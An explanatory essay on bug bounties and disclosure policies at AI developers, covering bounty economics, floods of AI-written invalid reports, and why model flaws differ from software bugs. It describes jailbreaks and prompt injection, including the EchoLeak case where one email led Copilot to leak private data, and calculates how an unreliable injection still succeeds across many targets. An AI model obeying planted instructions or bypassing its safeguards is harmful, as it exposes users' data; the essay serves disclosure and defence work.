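# Bug bounties and public security disclosure by AI developers, and what they show about safety practice

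## What a bug bounty and a disclosure policy are

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for valid reports of faults in a company's products. A vulnerability disclosure policy (or disclosure policy) is a company's published rules on how outsiders should report a fault and what the company will do with the report, whether or not it pays. Both come from the software industry. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first adopted them mainly for the ordinary software around their models, and later partly extended them to the models' behaviour.

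Companies usually set up a bug bounty or a disclosure policy because their own testers miss things. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) starts from this premise. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guide with the National Security Agency and security bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. Most of it covers what should happen to a report after an outsider sends it in.

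### One report, from discovery to advisory

In an invented example, a researcher notices that a desktop program keeps its user's password in a file that any other program on the same computer can read. This is a vulnerability, a fault that lets someone break a security property of a system, here the secrecy of the password. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a definition that covers violations of an "explicit or implicit security policy", so the fault counts even if nobody at the company ever wrote down that passwords must stay secret. A misspelt menu in the same program is also a bug, but it isn't a vulnerability because it breaks no security property.

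A company's disclosure policy sets out in advance which products outsiders may test and how. CISA and its partners advise companies to make that scope as wide as possible, because arbitrary limits do not constrain attackers. They also advise companies to ask researchers to do no more than confirm that a fault exists. For the password file, that means reading only their own password on their own machine. The policy should also contain a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against researchers who test in good faith and within the rules. CISA's sample wording binds only the company. If a third party sues a researcher, the company promises only to make it known that it authorised the testing.

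A researcher who has confirmed a fault must decide whether to tell the company, make it public or sell the finding. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC argues for waiting because a public warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives. The report to the vendor normally includes a summary, a minimal demonstration and some assessment of the impact. If the vendor does not answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, a go-between such as CERT/CC or CISA. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* states the goal of having the agency, vendor and reporter all publish at the same time.

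From here on the company makes most of the decisions. It should acknowledge the report within a set time; CISA suggests two to three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims for three. The company then triages reports, sorting them into valid, invalid, duplicate and out of scope, and giving the valid ones a severity. A duplicate usually earns nothing, however much work went into it. Some companies do the triage themselves, while others hand part or all of it to a bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which runs programmes for many clients.

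A fault's severity can be rated on a public scale, and often a second scale is used to set payment. The public scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), gives a score from 0 to 10 based on judgements about how an attacker would reach the fault, what access the attack needs, and how badly it would damage secrecy, integrity or availability. Our password file would score lower because the attacker must already have a program running on the victim's computer, but higher because the password is then fully exposed. For payment, an earlier version of OpenAI's bounty rules started from Bugcrowd's rating table. OpenAI kept the right to change both priority and reward at its "sole discretion", so the company paying for a finding also judged its severity, though it promised a detailed explanation to anyone whose finding it downgraded. Under those rules, most rewards were between $200 and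 $6,500, and findings in the lowest class, "informational", earned no money.

The vendor's engineers write the fix. CISA and its partners recommend that the vendor show it to the researcher, who can check that it works, and search the product for other faults of the same class. Every customer of a desktop program then has to install the update, but a company can repair a fault on its own servers in an afternoon without any user noticing.

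That difference affects what the public record contains. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a standard identifier for one publicly disclosed vulnerability. CVE Numbering Authorities issue the numbers, and a company can become one for its own products, as OpenAI has. OpenAI usually reserves a number while it is working on the fix and makes the record public at disclosure. It generally assigns numbers only for software that it distributes, not for server-side issues, so its CVE records show little of what researchers find in its hosted services. Its rules cover reports from outside parties, whereas CISA and its partners ask suppliers to assign numbers to vulnerabilities that their own staff discover as well.

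The last document is the advisory, a public notice that describes the vulnerability, its severity and what customers should do, and often credits the finder. CISA and its partners tell companies to avoid "silent fixes", in which a vendor repairs a vulnerability and never mentions it, partly because customers are slower to install an update when they don't know what it repairs.

Who decides when to publish is the most contested point in the sequence. A deadline gives the finder some power, since the vendor knows that the details will come out on a certain date whether or not the fix is ready. CISA and its partners don't fix the length of the embargo (the agreed period of secrecy) and expect both sides to adjust it, but they warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because somebody else may find the same fault. Bounty rules can take away the power that a deadline gives the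 finder. In that earlier version, OpenAI told researchers to keep details confidential until its security team released them, which it aimed to do within 90 days. This aim is weaker than a deadline, because the researcher still needs permission after the 90 days have passed.

### Four ways in, and one way out

Announcements and press reports often fail to distinguish between four arrangements. The simplest is a contact address, which is an inbox or web form with perhaps a few lines of text. An unpaid disclosure policy also states what outsiders may test, how they should report and what they can expect in return. A public bounty adds payment and is open to anyone who meets its terms. A private bounty also pays, but the company chooses the researchers, and other people usually cannot see what it covers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) used nearly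 the same categories to sort the documents of 264 AI companies. It also reports ten private programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see.

A company can have several of these at once. Many websites have a file named security.txt that lists where researchers can report security problems, and OpenAI's lists a Bugcrowd bounty page, a disclosure policy and an email address. Some organizations are legally required to have a policy. CISA and its partners note that a US directive requires federal civilian agencies to publish one, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of suppliers operating in the Union. Where the law requires every company to have a policy, we can learn little about a particular company from the fact that it has one.

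All four arrangements cover inbound reports, which a company receives about its own products. AI developers also send outbound reports about faults they find in other people's software, sometimes with their own models. The terms for inbound and outbound reports can differ a good deal. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits the company to reporting privately at first and having a security engineer review each finding before it is sent. The policy sets no strict publication timetable, and it reserves the right to publish without the vendor's consent in certain cases, for instance if the vendor is unlikely to act. OpenAI also generally does not take part in other companies' bounties. A researcher reporting a fault to OpenAI under the earlier bounty rules had no comparable right to publish without the company's consent. An outbound policy may help the makers of other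 software, but it gives no evidence about the developer's own products.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injection

The password fault in the invented example could occur in any program, but AI models can also have faults in how they behave. "AI flaw" is the broad term for any reportable fault in an AI system's behaviour, whether or not it is a vulnerability.

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving help or information that its operator has ruled out. For example, an online bookshop might have a chatbot that must never reveal how a novel ends. The shop could train the model to decline questions about endings and add a filter that blocks any answer containing one. Real AI developers use safeguards to block help that could do serious harm.

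A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a customer might word a question so that the chatbot reveals who the murderer is. If the same wording works for every novel in the shop, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. A universal jailbreak is much more serious than one that works on a single question. OpenAI's present safety bounty excludes jailbreak results such as rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine, whereas finding universal jailbreaks is the first objective of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

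In prompt injection, someone other than the user plants text in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. Suppose a publisher hides a line in a book's description telling any chatbot to recommend that book first. A customer asks for something on gardening, and the chatbot, having read the description along with the rest of the catalogue, recommends the publisher's thriller first. The result here is a bad recommendation, but the same fault matters more in an agent, an AI system that can act on a user's behalf, for example by sending email. OpenAI wants reports of attacker text that can "reliably hijack a victim's agent". Prompt injection is closer to an ordinary vulnerability than the case of the customer who coaxes out an ending, because its victim is someone other than the attacker.

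### The first bounties for AI

The first proposals to pay for reports of AI flaws concerned bias. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) traces the idea to two articles from 2018. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) proposed that developers try bounties for both bias and safety. It argued that people outside a company had little incentive to look for such problems and no formal process for reporting them, so journalists and civil society groups had done much of the work in public. It acknowledged that the analogy with software security was imperfect and that some flaws would have no ready fix, but suggested that a bounty might pay for reports of those anyway, because accurate documentation is valuable to users in itself.

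Twitter ran the first such programme a year later. Users had complained in 2020 that its automatic image cropping treated people of different races unequally, and the company's own analysis had confirmed unequal treatment. From 30 July to 6 August 2021, Twitter (2021) gave anyone with a HackerOne account the cropping model and its code, and asked them to find harms its staff had not identified. Entrants had to submit working code and propose a score for their finding. Four judges graded the entries on criteria including the type of harm, its severity and the number of people affected. Five winners shared $7,000.

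Twitter's bias bounty was more a contest than a standing bounty. The company ran it separately from its security programme and said it would close any bias report sent there as "Not Applicable". The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harms from AI, saw value in the experiment but, as Kucenko and colleagues summarise, objected that extra points for harms to large numbers of people would steer entrants away from harms to small groups. It also objected that the target was safe for Twitter, because the company had already published the flaws it knew of and partly withdrawn the tool. Twitter held no further public bias bounty.

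OpenAI's first bounty, announced on 11 April 2023, returned to the conventional model (OpenAI, 2023). Bugcrowd managed it, and rewards ran from $200 to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries". Jailbreaks and other issues with the content of prompts and answers were out of scope unless they had a further security impact that OpenAI could verify directly. OpenAI said it excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. It sent people who found them to a separate, unpaid form. Brundage and his co-authors had considered nearly the same objection and thought it could be overcome. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, criticized the bounty's ban on publishing. She told TechTarget that issues OpenAI chose not to fix could still pose a significant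 risk, and that the public should know about them.

OpenAI has since opened a second bounty for some safety issues that are not security vulnerabilities, and other developers pay for certain jailbreaks. Companies present these programmes as a sign that they take such problems seriously. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its first bounty opened under the heading "Our commitment to secure AI". An outsider can read the rules, the advertised rewards and any advisories the company issues, but normally cannot see which reports it rejected or which severity ratings it lowered. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* presented bounties as a way for outsiders to check developers' claims, but cautioned that they cannot ensure that a system is safe, and that without explicit rules for handling private submissions they "will provide little assurance".

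## What bug bounties have done for ordinary software

Netscape ran a forerunner of today's bug bounties in 1995, and researchers can now study a long record of payments and reports from conventional bounties. Supporters claim that bounties bring in more reports, find bugs at lower cost than employees do, and make the product safer. The data support the first claim fairly well, support the second only if we leave out some large costs, and provide almost no evidence either way on the third.

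### What each bug costs

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of the bounty programs for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, an average of roughly $1,160, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190, an average of roughly $3,000. Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

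Network Computing quotes a calculation that rewards cost Google $485 a day and Mozilla $658, while one developer on a browser security team would cost about $500 a day, assuming a $100,000 salary and 50% overhead. So for roughly the price of one employee, each company learned of about a quarter of the vulnerabilities it patched. Finifter and colleagues concluded that bounties were 2 to 100 times more cost-effective than hiring expert researchers, though the range is too wide for the exact multiple to mean much. Part of the saving comes from paying researchers nothing for weeks of work that turn up no bug. Most recipients had earned only one reward. According to Threatpost's *Researchers Find Bug Bounty Programs Pay Economic Rewards*, the top earner in Mozilla's programme made $141,000 over three years, less than a talented researcher could earn on a vendor's staff.

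*An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (Walshe and Simpson, 2020) examined the public records of 212 programmes on HackerOne and 99 on Bugcrowd. The average programme cost $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, and received 156 valid reports a year, around 13 of them critical, at about $540 per valid report. Walshe and Simpson estimated the first-year cost of an extra software engineer in London at $65,133. They concluded that a bounty programme costs less than hiring two engineers, though it also costs more than hiring one. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited because the study has no figure for how many vulnerabilities an engineer finds in a year.

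The $84,000 also covers only rewards. Sridhar and Ng (2021) point out in *Hacking for good* that it omits platform subscriptions, programme management and the staff time spent sifting reports. They report that public programmes engage 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports, so sifting can be a heavy burden. Markovich and Kretschmer (2025), using Bugcrowd's own data, likewise found that private programmes outperform public ones. Rewards cost little per valid bug, but none of these studies compared the full cost of a programme with what the same money would have bought in staff.

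### Pay, age and competition

Sridhar and Ng tested whether higher rewards bring in more bug reports, using HackerOne's internal records from 2014 to 2020, which cover over 50,000 valid reports. (Ng worked at HackerOne.) They estimated a price elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2, so a company that doubles its rewards can expect only 10% to 20% more valid reports. They infer that many researchers work largely for experience, reputation or altruistic reasons. The estimate is probably too low, because they had no measure of how severe each bug was.

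A better test came in July 2024, when Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010 while leaving rewards in two other programmes roughly unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the months before and after. The average payment per bug rose by 177% and the number of bugs by 37%, from about 35 a month to 48. That is an elasticity of 0.2, at the top of Sridhar and Ng's range. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional tripled, from 1.5 a month to 4.7, while the two comparison programmes showed no significant change. The number of bugs rated high or critical rose by only 55%, although the average payment for them more than tripled.

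Wang and colleagues also checked for a sudden jump in July 2024, which would be stronger evidence that the money was the cause. They found a jump in flaws in the most sensitive services but not in the total. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Some may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained.

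Bug reports also decline as a programme ages. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that reports usually peak within weeks of launch and then decline roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme receives about 16% as many reports in its hundredth week as in its first.

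The proposed explanation is that each researcher has a particular set of skills and soon runs out of things to try on any one product. In the model, a researcher who finds k bugs in a programme earns total rewards that rise as about k^1.40, but the probability of finding that many falls as k^-1.85. The expected payoff is the product of the two, which shrinks as k^-0.45, so it makes sense to move on. For someone who works across many programmes, the expected payoff instead grows slightly, as k^0.19. A company therefore gains more from attracting new researchers than from keeping the old ones. The number of bugs found in a programme did grow a little faster than the number of researchers.

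Walshe and Simpson, by contrast, plotted six programmes and saw a fairly constant rate of discovery after the first rush. Sridhar and Ng's much larger dataset suggests a continuing decline. Programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than those at the 25th, and the median programme received only four a month. Sridhar and Ng could not account for changes in scope, such as new products, which give researchers new bugs to find.

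It is less clear whether new programmes take reports away from old ones. Maillart and colleagues found that each launch in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme. Sridhar and Ng objected that cause and effect could run the other way, since companies may sign up because they see others receiving many reports. To address this, they estimated the effect using the number of publicly reported data breaches in the preceding nine months, reasoning that breaches in the news push boards to open a bounty but don't otherwise change how many bugs researchers report. They found no significant effect, but their estimate was negative and quite imprecise, so it doesn't rule out some competition.

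### From more reports to a safer product

A falling number of reports may mean that a product has fewer bugs left or only that researchers have gone elsewhere, and a rising number is just as hard to interpret. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, argue that the value of a report depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own staff did. A company gains nothing by paying for a report of a flaw its staff were about to find. Fixing a flaw that no attacker would ever have found protects nobody, and the patch may even draw attention to it.

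They collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders filed 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones, and found a different mix of flaws than staff did. Chromium's staff most often reported code that reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory the program has already released. Outsiders also focused more on the stable releases that the public uses. This is good evidence that a bounty complements a company's own testing. It doesn't show how many of the outsiders' bugs the staff would have found a little later, a question that Wang and colleagues also list as open for Google.

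Atefi and colleagues counted how often a second person independently reported a known vulnerability, to gauge how easily an attacker might find it. This happened with 8.6% of the vulnerabilities in Chromium's stable releases and 9.3% of those in Firefox's. Many of the second reports came within days of the first, and the rest were spread over a long period. Some bugs seem easy to find, while others can stay hidden for a long time. Fixing the easy ones early leaves attackers fewer bugs to exploit, but these figures don't show how many attacks it prevents, because attackers don't report the bugs they find.

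Attackers are known to have exploited only 37 of the Chromium vulnerabilities and 18 of the Firefox ones. Most of the others may have been flaws nobody would have used, or the fixes may have arrived in time. The exploited flaws tended to be more serious than those outsiders report. In Chromium, 71% of them had high severity, compared with 45% of external reports. Atefi and colleagues suggest that companies could get more from their bounties by steering researchers towards the kinds of flaw that attackers use, though they caution that 55 cases are too few to generalise from.

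A more direct test would be whether companies suffer fewer data breaches after opening a bounty, but no study so far gives a convincing answer. *Does the Outsider Help?* reports that adopting a bounty increases the number of breaches, by an amount that depends on how risk-averse the firm is. One possible reason is that bounties attract malicious hackers as well as well-meaning ones. In the theoretical model of *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, by contrast, rewards divert some hackers from attacking to reporting. A single surprising result and a model without field data are weak evidence. The reported rise might also mean that companies with a bounty notice more breaches, or that the companies most worried about attacks are the ones that open a bounty.

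### Which companies open a bounty

This last possibility is a selection problem, and it affects almost any comparison between companies with and without a bounty. Suppose one bank has forty security engineers and opens a bounty, while another has two and doesn't, because they couldn't keep up with the reports. If attackers break into the second bank more often, the likely reason is its shortage of engineers. The first bank's bounty is a sign of a capability it already had. Walshe and Simpson mention that the Building Security in Maturity Model, an industry framework, classes running a bounty as a mature activity, so we should expect bounties mostly at companies that already do many other things well.

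Such differences matter in Sridhar and Ng's data. Their model with revenue, industry, fame, rewards and programme age explained less than 4% of the variation in monthly reports, but this rose to 39% when they gave each programme its own fixed baseline. Companies evidently differ in lasting ways that the original variables don't capture, which may well include the quality of their security teams. Satisfied customers are also over-represented, because most companies on HackerOne start with a private programme and open it to the public only if they like the results.

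Selection can also make bounties look worse than they are. Sridhar and Ng assume that breaches in the news push boards to sign up for bounty programs. If so, a company's own breach presumably does too, and bounties will be common among companies with bad security records.

Google and Mozilla spent almost the same on rewards for flaws in Chrome and Firefox, yet Firefox had far more critical vulnerabilities. Finifter and colleagues attribute this to Chrome's architecture, which separates the browser's parts and gives each limited privileges, so a flaw in one does less damage. A convincing study of bounties and safety would need companies that opened bounties at random, or at least for reasons unrelated to their security. Without such a study, the existence of a bounty is weak evidence about a software company's security or an AI developer's safety practice.

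### Reports written by AI

The main results in all these studies come from data gathered before AI tools changed who sends reports and how many. Sending an invalid report carries no penalty, but the effort of writing one used to keep the numbers down. Now a sender can use a language model to write a plausible but invalid report with very little work, while an engineer still has to read it, try to reproduce the fault and explain the rejection. Wang and colleagues date the influx of such "slop" to 2025 and note that the load on reviewers sometimes became critical.

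Several programmes have since closed or paused. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, announced that they were ending their bounty on HackerOne. They had received seven AI-generated submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026), and lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg said he wanted to "reduce the noise". Intel has suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* reports that experts suspect AI-generated submissions were the cause there too, but Intel has not confirmed this.

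Google followed on 1 October 2026, when its open-source bug bounty stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. The bounty covers software that Google publishes for anyone to use, such as the programming language Go. Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). It will still process earlier reports and promises an update in the first quarter of 2027.

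AI tools also find many real bugs, which puts a different kind of pressure on software developers. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 update and 966 in its September update, an increase that TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program following ‘significant rise’* (2026) links to AI-assisted discovery. Tom's Hardware reports that Linux maintainers said they were "completely overwhelmed" as the kernel reached a record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release. A bounty pays people to send more reports to companies that already have more than they can handle. Sifting those reports may now be the largest cost of running a public programme. The 2013 and 2020 comparisons with staff left out that cost, so their conclusions that bounties are cheap may no longer hold.

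For the same reason, closing a bounty does not necessarily weaken security. Engineers who no longer have to reject reports of invented bugs can spend that time fixing real ones. That work still needs people. TechRadar cites tests by 1Password's researchers in which about half of AI-written patches left at least one existing way to exploit the flaw. A company can also move the bounty money to work it is short of. Google is pointing researchers to a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source code. In March 2026, a group including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security initiatives, partly to help them deal with slop reports.

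Google's halt is also narrower than most headlines suggested. Its open-source programme still takes reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems through which the code reaches its users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* reports that flaws closely linked to Google's cloud or AI products go to separate programmes that remain open. The number of valid reports was modest even before the surge in submissions. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, the open-source programme and another for abuse of Google's services together produced 367 distinct vulnerabilities in 2023 and 2024, about 15 a month.

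The effect of ending bounty payments depends largely on whether outsiders can still report flaws. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its top researchers, cited by Sridhar and Ng, nearly a quarter had withheld a vulnerability because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. A company that stops paying but keeps its policy and safe harbour avoids that problem, and the low elasticities suggest that many people would keep reporting. But those who stop may be its most valuable reporters, since exceptional reports were among the kinds that increased most when Google's programme raised its pay.

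## How a flaw in an AI model differs from a software bug

Studies of conventional bounties concern faults that an engineer can usually reproduce, trace to particular lines of code and fix by changing those lines. Any of these steps may fail for a fault in a model's behaviour. AI developers cite these differences as reasons for not paying for reports about their models. Some of the differences are large, while others are only matters of degree.

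### The same input, different results

The desktop program in the earlier example writes the password to a readable file every time it runs, so one demonstration is enough to confirm the flaw. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, usually choosing each one at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. Conventional software also has intermittent faults, such as those that appear only when two operations overlap, but an engineer who finds the cause in the code can often trigger the fault on purpose.

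A result may change with the model as well as by chance. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that closely related models can respond differently to the same text, and that later training can make a fault disappear and come back. Google's staff sometimes could not reproduce a fault even with a well-written report and a clear video. When an attempt failed, they could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the attack worked "about once every hundred times" and they should keep trying.

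To qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty, a prompt injection that hijacks another person's agent must work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement applies this threshold only to this kind of flaw.

An attack that succeeds much less than half the time can still be useful to an attacker. Suppose that planted text hijacks an agent on 5% of tries, and that the tries are independent. The chance that 60 tries all fail is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. An attacker who emails the text to 60 users of the agent can expect three hijacks and loses almost nothing on the 57 failures.

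In practice, attempts may not be independent. If the attack works only with certain settings, 60 attempts against one person might all fail, while one attempt against each of 60 people would probably succeed against a few.

The case for a threshold is that somebody at the company has to check each report, and the work grows quickly as attacks become less reliable:

| Success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 5 tries | Chance of at least one success in 60 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing a success |
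|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 5% | 23% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 45% | 299 |

A reviewer needs five tries to test a claim that meets OpenAI's threshold, but 59 failed tries to reject a false claim of a 5% success rate with similar confidence. At two minutes a try, rejecting one such invalid report takes about two hours, and bounty programmes now receive a great many invalid reports.

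It is also hard to tell whether a fix has worked. If an attack that used to succeed 5% of the time fails 20 times in a row after an engineer changes something, the change may have worked, but that would happen 36% of the time even if the engineer had changed nothing.

OpenAI has given a similar reason in connection with its security bounty. A reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it and makes its impact clear, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

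*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% figure "far too high of a burden" because a single success can do substantial damage. Its example, a terrorist group that needs only one jailbreak to work, doesn't fit because OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks altogether. The objection does hold for prompt injections, as the 60 emails show. The post also quotes softer wording from the bounty's detailed rules, under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke. Someone with a damaging attack that works 5% of the time can't tell from these two texts whether OpenAI would pay for it.

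The cost argument for a minimum success rate may also be getting weaker. OpenAI's engineers already use the company's own models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes, an effort Help Net Security identifies as its Defense Factory. If a machine can run 300 tries overnight, a company could ask researchers for a measured success rate rather than set a minimum, and pay less for unreliable attacks. OpenAI's security bounty already pays more for better reports, through a multiplier on the base reward.

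### No line of code to change

An engineer fixes the password fault by changing the few lines that write the file. The bookshop chatbot that reveals how a novel ends has no such lines. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training adjusted together, and engineers usually cannot point to the ones responsible for the leak. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), from the US policy group ARI, gives examples of what developers do instead, such as retraining the model to avoid a subject, filtering what users can ask and what the model can answer, or restricting access to the most capable versions.

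Retraining and filters may both fail to fix the flaw. Retraining relies on examples, so the chatbot may learn to refuse the wording in the report but still answer the same question worded differently. A filter is often a model too and makes its own mistakes, and a stricter one will also block customers who only want to read a review. Some companies prefer to accept a small risk. GitHub, in rules quoted by Piao and colleagues, accepts the low risk of certain AI flaws as "a security/usability trade-off".

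Duplicate reports of AI flaws are also hard to identify. In conventional software, two reports are duplicates if one code change fixes both. Two jailbreaks with different wording may or may not share a cause, and the company may find out only after retraining the model. Google rewards only the first person to report a fault, and it gave the difficulty of identifying duplicates as one reason for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty. Without a workable rule, a company might pay many people for variations on one trick, or pay only the first and reject others whose variations still work after the fix.

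### The model, the application and the data

Fixing a flaw that involves a model doesn't always require changing the model. EchoLeak was a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions by searching a user's mail and documents. A single email containing an attacker's instructions could cause Copilot to send the attacker private data without the victim clicking on anything.

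Aim Labs, a security research team, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025). Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) dates the fix to May and the public record, CVE-2025-32711, to 11 June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw against real victims and customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The flaw still got a CVE number, whereas OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to faults on its own servers.

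The attack depended on weaknesses in several parts of the system. The model treated hostile text in the email as an instruction. The application had given the same model both a stranger's email and the user's private documents, and it left a way for data to leave through the model's answer. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but it missed the email. Reddy and Gujral's case study *EchoLeak* (2025) matches the steps of the attack to entries on two lists of common risks from OWASP, a security non-profit, one for language models and one for ordinary web applications.

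Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, says any system is open to this kind of theft if it can access private data, is exposed to hostile text and can send data out. He counted a dozen other products in which people had already found related attacks. An application's developer can stop the theft by removing any one of these three conditions, without changing the model, even though nobody yet knows how to train a model that never follows planted instructions. The claim that engineers can't patch AI flaws is therefore much stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injections.

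Since the fault may lie outside the model, a report that names only the model is often of little use. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and, because local laws differ, where the user was. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. In most of the reporting systems, people filing a report are asked only for the model's name or must put the other details in a free-text box.

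It is also harder for researchers to know which company should receive a report about a flaw in an AI model. Many AI applications run on another company's model, as Piao and colleagues point out, and the researcher may not know whose. The application's developer can still fix some flaws. Cursor's developers patched one that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection, although their disclosure policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities.

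One flaw can even affect models from several companies that share no code. In conventional software, a flaw spreads when many products contain the same component, and one repair to the component serves them all. Some jailbreaks work on several developers' models, probably because the companies train on overlapping text with similar methods, but each company has to find its own remedy. Longpre and colleagues call flaws of this kind "universal". (A universal jailbreak is something else, and may work on only one model.)

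Anyone who finds such a flaw normally has to report it to each company separately, and the companies may not act. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues found that one kind of invisible change to a text could disrupt several commercial language systems. Boucher's team received little response, and most providers did not fix the problem at the time.

### Harm in the answer itself

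EchoLeak broke a familiar security property, the secrecy of the victim's data. A jailbreak usually breaks no such property, because it happens in the user's own account and exposes nobody else's data. Google says that jailbreaks typically affect only "a user's own session", which makes their impact hard to assess.

Any harm comes from what the user later does with the answer, and depends partly on whether they could have found the same information elsewhere. Google (2023) therefore excluded harmful uses of its AI products that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that is already online.

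CVSS, the usual severity scale, works well for EchoLeak but badly for a jailbreak. EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10. An attacker could easily exploit it over the internet without an account or any action by the victim, and the damage could spread beyond the component at fault. The scorer rated the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity as low, with no loss of availability.

Under the same version of the formula, a jailbreak that gives its user dangerous biological detail can score 0, however easy the attack is. It exposes nobody's data, alters nothing and leaves the service running, so all three kinds of loss are rated "none". A scorer might instead count the bypassed safeguard as a low loss of integrity. An easy attack by someone with an ordinary account would then score 4.3, or medium, the same as an equally easy jailbreak that produces a rude poem.

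CVSS also has no entry for how often an attack works. The closest entry is attack complexity, which this version of the scale rates only as low or high. Some companies have written their own scales instead. Piao and colleagues report that Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws and that Google assesses probability as well as impact.

### Whether AI flaws need rules of their own

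Security researchers disagree about whether these differences call for new disclosure policies, and Piao and colleagues describe the two positions. One is that existing policies are enough because the outcome is what matters. If a fault exposes users' data, the company should pay to fix it whether the attacker used a prompt injection or an SQL injection, a much older attack in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command. On this view, AI is new in that people expect companies to prevent more kinds of harm than they do with other software. For example, people don't expect a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter.

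The wording of companies' policies gives this position some support. Companies accept AI flaws more readily when they define them by the security property at stake, such as access to data, than when they use a label such as "jailbreak". Piao and colleagues also infer that most vendors agree with the position, since 82% have no rules specific to AI. That inference is weak because 96 of the 216 vendors without such rules had no reporting channel of any kind, so their lack of AI rules does not show what they think a disclosure policy should contain.

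The opposing view is that the mechanism matters because it determines what a company can do with a report. Some vendors send reports about model behaviour to a separate address. In what they call a "provocative simplification", Piao and colleagues describe software engineers receiving the ordinary reports and data scientists receiving the AI ones. They then ask how a data scientist is supposed to patch anything.

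They also note that companies with long experience of handling reports, such as Google and Microsoft, have written detailed rules for AI, and that the platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added AI categories to their forms. These steps are better evidence than other companies' silence, although large companies also have more staff to write rules.

Google's first year of results suggests that an ordinary bug bounty can handle the AI flaws that most resemble software vulnerabilities. Google received more than 140 reports about generative AI, and about one in six led its product teams to take corrective action, a rate similar to that of its other bounties. But Google had excluded jailbreaks from the start, so the results don't show whether a bounty can handle the harder cases.

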